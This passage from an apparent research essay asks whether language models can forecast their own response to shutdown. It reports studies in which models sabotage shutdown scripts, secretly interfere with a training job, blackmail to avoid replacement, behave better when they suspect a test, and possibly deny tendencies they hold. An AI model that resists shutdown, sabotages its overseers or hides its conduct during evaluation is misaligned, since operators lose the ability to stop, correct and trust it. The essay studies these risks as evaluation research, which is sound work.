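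Forecasts and commitments need different tests. A forecast is accurate if it matches D(a, C), the average of π(a | x) over the relevant situations, measured in conversations that do not contain the forecast. A commitment s is effective if, with s in the context, the average of π(a | s, x) differs from D(a, C) in the promised direction. A model could pass the test for commitments even if it could not accurately forecast any of its tendencies, just as a person can keep a promise to be punctual without knowing how often they are late.

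In the sycophancy tests, the models' declarations that they would judge independently were a poor forecast of their behaviour when nobody had asked them about it, since they gave in on 55% of the dilemmas. They did almost always treat the declaration as a commitment while it remained in the conversation, although the wording of the questions may explain this.

A promise that a model makes in one conversation may not count as a commitment in the next. Although the same weights produce both the promise and the later conduct, making the promise doesn't change them, so it gives nobody a reason to expect the model to act differently. A developer who wants to rely on such a promise has to keep it in the model's context or train it into the weights, and then measure the model's conduct again.

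## Could a model know how it would respond to a real shutdown?

A model that resists one kind of shutdown may accept another, so anyone checking its forecast must first decide which shutdowns count. In 2025, Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. According to Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown to finish the problems, sometimes even after being warned that a shutdown message might appear and that it should comply. Other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, resisted less often.

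### One word for several tendencies

Google DeepMind built a similar test to find out why Gemini resisted, and ran each version 1,000 times. In the versions where the shutdown interrupted the task, the researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action triggered the shutdown.

| What the model was told | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the message appeared | 7% |
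| A shutdown message may appear, and you must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and you will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Shut down now that the task is finished | 100% |

Gemini also failed if it tried to hand in its answers early or save them, so the 7% doesn't mean that it sabotaged the other 93% of shutdowns. When it failed after the advance warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to finish its task or at least keep its progress. The failures stopped once the instructions specified whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown mattered more. The same instructions worked for o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. Palisade's own attempt at clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Its wording was less effective in Google DeepMind's version of the test too, so the rate depends on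 small differences in phrasing.

Google DeepMind concludes that conflicting instructions explain this behaviour better than a drive to survive, though its results don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation. A commenter on the post objects that the model may understand that staying on helps with almost any goal, but give explicit instructions more weight. Someone defending the study replies that the model only needs to notice that a shutdown would stop its current task. The clear instruction may have removed the only reason to resist, or it may have hidden a reason that is still there. Both accounts predict the same behaviour in this test, but their predictions would differ if the model had an aim that nobody gave it and no instruction about priorities.

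Newer models show the same sensitivity to circumstances. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took recorded programming work, cut each recording off at a random point, inserted a request to stop, and asked a model to respond as if it were mid-task. They tested seven models on 50 bug fixes from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 sessions recorded by real developers. Six wordings of the request and ten positions in each recording gave 63,000 responses. The model could ask to have the request's digital signature checked to see whether it came from the operator. In a smaller set of runs, it could not check. The table shows how often each model failed to stop.

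| Model | Bug fixes, with check | Bug fixes, no check | Command line, with check | Command line, no check | Developer sessions, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 11.0% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 0% |
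| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0% | 23.0% | 0% |

For Qwen, an accurate forecast could range from under 1% to nearly half, depending on the task and whether it can verify the request. On the command-line tasks, Fable 5 always stopped when it could check who was asking, but carried on in 23% of cases when it couldn't. Some of those decisions to carry on were reasonable caution. Biyani and colleagues also tested cases where stopping was a mistake, by hiding fake stop requests in files that the models read during their work. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none.

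In the developer sessions, however, 60.8% of the failures to stop came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about the request's authority does not explain all of them. Kimi confirmed one scheduled shutdown and then asked for a delay because its finished work was still "unsubmitted". It treated a different request, which included a notice that its budget was running out, as a reason to work faster.

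Timing also mattered, but its effect differed between models. On the bug fixes, DeepSeek's rate rose from 1.6% near the start of the recording to 6.1% near the end. On the command-line tasks, Qwen's fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because it became less suspicious of the request. So "I would be tempted to carry on if I had nearly finished" would be a fair description of DeepSeek on the bug fixes but not of Qwen on the command-line tasks.

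These tests also cover only what a model does once a request arrives. As Biyani and colleagues point out, a model that manipulated its operator into never sending one would score as fully compliant. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave models more room for such conduct by simulating an AI company that was about to run a training job the tested model had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which almost always stopped when it could verify the request, interfered with the job in 19 of 20 runs and did so secretly in 11 of them. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and adapted the scenario to Gemini, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. They also mention similar conduct by Gemini as an agent facing shutdown, but give no rate.

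The same act of resistance can have different causes. The email scenarios that Blandfort and Pawar used come from Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment. When the company in the scenario planned to replace the model with one that had opposite goals, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%. When the replacement had the same goals, Claude Opus 4 still did so in 86% of runs, but GPT-4.1 almost never did. GPT-4.1 seems to have been protecting its assigned goal, while the prospect of replacement was usually enough to lead Claude Opus 4 to blackmail.

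If a model has several such tendencies, its resistance has no single internal basis that it could report. It might still be able to report each tendency separately, but the question would have to specify the job, the authority behind the request and what would be lost in the shutdown.

### Does the model think the shutdown is real?

The word "real" adds a condition that an experimenter can't set directly, because it depends on how the model interprets the situation. In one version of the blackmail scenario, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment and should consider which before acting. Over 500 runs, the model classified the situation as an evaluation 64.8% of the time and as real 21.4% of the time, and gave no verdict in the rest. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it classified as real and 6.5% of those it classified as an evaluation.

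The difference is far too large to be chance, but the experiment doesn't establish that the belief caused the conduct. The model sorted the runs itself, and it may have been more likely to treat the threat as real when its reasoning was already heading towards blackmail. Anthropic also warns that the model's written reasoning may not reflect what it believes. A stronger test would directly change whether the model recognises the evaluation, while keeping the scenario the same.

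If recognising a test does suppress resistance, it acts as a mask, and the measured rate can be very misleading. Suppose a model resists 40% of the shutdowns it takes to be real and none of those it takes to be tests. If it takes nine out of ten staged shutdowns to be tests, the measured rate is

0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 0% = 4%.

In deployment, the model might believe nearly every shutdown is real, and its rate would then be close to 40%. If it forecast 4%, it would look accurate in the evaluation but underestimate its rate in real shutdowns by a factor of ten. A forecast of 40% would be right about real shutdowns but look wrong in the evaluation.

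Suspecting a test does not always make a model behave better. In Google DeepMind's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply. After an advance warning, it failed less often, but raised this possibility in 89% of those failures. If it took the challenge to be finishing the maths despite the shutdown, that suspicion may have encouraged it to resist. In the training-job scenario, Lynch and colleagues found secret sabotage in 7 of the 12 runs where Gemini 3.1 Pro said it might be in an evaluation and in 4 of the 8 where it did not. Those samples are too small to show an effect in either direction. The rate in real shutdowns could therefore be higher or lower than the measured one.

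Sorting runs by what the model says about the situation also misses cases where it recognises a test but doesn't mention it. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, found that the model could often tell evaluations from deployment without saying so. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness, which it did not always state. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such awareness significantly more often than earlier models did.

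One response is to make tests harder to tell from ordinary use. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The estimates averaged 0.95 for the bug fixes, 0.98 for the command-line tasks and 0.79 for the developer sessions, the last being close to the 0.81 they gave transcripts from real deployment. However, the shutdown request had raised the score for the developer sessions from 0.43, and the tested model may have judged the transcripts differently.

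OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that its simulations predicted how often models misbehaved in actual use, and that models suspected they were being tested about as often in the simulations as in actual use. Such simulations are a promising way to measure common misconduct, but real shutdowns in which a model has both a reason and an opportunity to resist may be too rare to check a prediction against.

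Training can also make a test misleading. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on prompts very similar to the blackmail evaluation significantly reduced blackmail but did not improve the model's results on a separate assessment of its behaviour. A low blackmail rate in a familiar scenario may therefore show only that the model has learned how to behave in that scenario.

A model asked how it would respond to a real shutdown has the same difficulty as the experimenter. It would have to know how often it would believe a shutdown was real, and how it would act if it did. A question about shutdown in a chat with no other context may look like a test. If the model answers by simulating the scene, it may then simulate how it behaves when it suspects a test.

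### Asking first and testing afterwards

The most direct evidence would come from asking a model to forecast its response to a shutdown, then running a shutdown test on the same model in separate conversations. No published study seems to have done this, although a developer may have done it without drawing attention to the result. The closest published work is the part of Blandfort and Pawar's study that used the agentic misalignment scenarios, though these gave the models no shutdown script to disable. There, watching the models in newly written scenarios predicted their conduct much better than asking them did.

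The conditions in *ShutdownMod* would suit such a study. An experimenter could ask Qwen how often it would keep working after a verified or unverified shutdown request, early or late in a job, and compare its answers with the measured rates. The experimenter could also ask Qwen the same questions about AI agents in general, and ask a closely related model to predict Qwen's behavior. Qwen's rates vary enough for a good forecast to stand out. Fable 5's rates hardly vary when it can check the request, so a forecast of zero for every such condition would be nearly perfect but would reveal almost nothing about self-knowledge.

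### Why might "I would comply" be false?

Some of a model's predictions about itself appear wrong because the test covers a different situation from the question. If Fable 5 said that it would accept a shutdown from its operator, its record with verified requests would support that statement. It ignored unverified requests in 23% of command-line cases, but this would not make the statement false, because it had no way of knowing that the operator had sent them.

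Suppose a model says it would comply with a shutdown, then resists in a test that matches the question. It may not have known that it would resist, meaning that no information about this tendency reached the activations that produced its answer. If so, its errors should persist however the question is phrased and whatever the answer would lead to, and there is no obvious reason for them to make the model look better than it is.

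Ignorance could explain why self-reports in the misalignment scenarios barely tracked which conditions led to misconduct. It doesn't fully explain why the self-reports predicted so little misconduct, because Blandfort and Pawar's models underestimated it by only about half as much when asked about AI agents in general.

The answer may instead be a sentence the model has learned to give whether or not it matches its behavior. Blandfort and Pawar found a pattern that suggests this when they asked six models about the use of a forbidden tool under pressure. They asked each model about itself and about the other five by name, and every model gave practically the same denial for all six. A model hiding its own tendency would have no obvious reason to deny the same tendency in its competitors. But when asked about AI agents in general, the models gave answers that varied with the situation and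 had some relation to what they did. Even when given a full description of how the pressure would increase, five of the six models still predicted exactly zero for themselves in every condition.

Developers have good reasons to train models in ways that could produce such wording. Anthropic trains Claude on documents and example answers based on its constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave, and says that this reduces misaligned behavior on unfamiliar tests. The same training could make "I would accept a shutdown" both a habitual answer and a true one. The danger is that later training changes the behavior but not the answer. To test for this, researchers could train several copies of a model to resist shutdown to different degrees, without giving them any text about it, and ask each copy whether it would accept a shutdown. If the copies behave differently but all promise to comply,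 either the answer is fixed or the models do not know that their behavior has changed.

To conceal a tendency to resist, the model would have to detect it and deny it because of what an admission would lead to. Its answers to the same question might then depend on who seems to be reading them, or on whether an admission would lead to retraining. Researchers could also look for an internal pattern that is active while the model answers and predicts which copies will resist. If those copies falsely denied the tendency but accurately admitted it when researchers blocked a later part of the computation, the information must have been present. That alone would not establish a motive, because training can suppress a report without one, as it seems to do with injected concepts.

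Attempts to get around a motive for concealment have so far revealed little. Promising anonymity did not change the models' denials. Blandfort and Pawar also tried a survey method that lets the respondent choose an answer revealing nothing. How often one model chose that answer correlated with how often it gave in to users, at 0.47, but other models did not show this effect. The correlation could reflect concealment by that model, or training that made it hedge on sensitive subjects.

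### What the answer is worth

A developer doesn't need to know why a denial is false to work out how much weight to give it. What matters is how much more often compliant models say "I would comply" than resistant ones do. Let a resistant model be one that resists at least 5% of the shutdowns it takes to be real. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of models like the one in question are resistant, and that 98% of compliant models and 90% of resistant ones say that they would comply. The probability that a model is resistant, given that it says this, is

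(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.98) = 0.090 / 0.972 ≈ 9.3%.

The answer lowers the probability by less than one percentage point, since nearly every model would have given it. An admission is much more informative. If the remaining models in each group say that they would resist, the probability becomes

(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.010 / 0.028 ≈ 36%.

Even then, the model is more likely to be compliant than resistant, but a developer would have good reason to investigate it. With these figures, fewer than 3 in 100 models would make such an admission.

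Asking a model the same question many times would add little evidence. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' predictions were highly stable when repeated, so a hundred denials from one model are little more evidence than one. Denials become stronger evidence only if resistant models become less likely to give them. If a method of questioning got half of the resistant models to admit they would resist, without increasing false admissions from compliant ones, a denial would lower the probability that a model is resistant from 10% to 5.4%.

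Pressing models to admit that they would resist shutdown is risky because compliant models may start to say so too. If 8% of compliant models said that they would resist, compared with 10% of resistant ones, an admission would raise the probability that a model would resist to only about 12%. When Blandfort and Pawar discouraged answers of zero or told models how common a behaviour was, the models reported more of it, but their answers matched their actual behaviour less well. Fiction is another source of false admissions. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic traces the misconduct in its scenarios partly to stories in which AI systems are deceptive and want to survive. A model trained on those stories could describe itself as similar to the AI systems in them without having the same tendencies.

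Tests of conduct are usually stronger evidence, but evaluation awareness can remove much of their advantage. Suppose a resistant model resists exactly 5% of the shutdowns it believes are real. If it believed every staged shutdown was real, it would have only about a 4.6% chance of completing 60 independent runs without resisting. Sixty runs without resistance would then lower the probability that the model is resistant from 10% to about 0.5%, assuming that compliant models never resist. But if the model takes nine out of ten runs to be tests and never resists in those, its chance of completing all 60 without resisting rises to 74%. The same result would then lower the probability only to 7.6%, not much further than the denial did.

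Redwood Research describes two ways to check whether an assessment would catch a misaligned model. Evaluators can find out whether the model is capable of fooling the tests, or plant misconduct in similar models and see whether the tests detect it. The article argues that neither kind of evidence is currently strong. A developer could also use the second method to replace the invented figures above with measurements, by training some copies of a model to resist only those shutdowns they take to be real, asking them what they would do, and counting how many deny that they would resist. Even those figures might be too optimistic for a tendency that arose in ordinary training, because the planted tendencies that models have described best were simple and recent.
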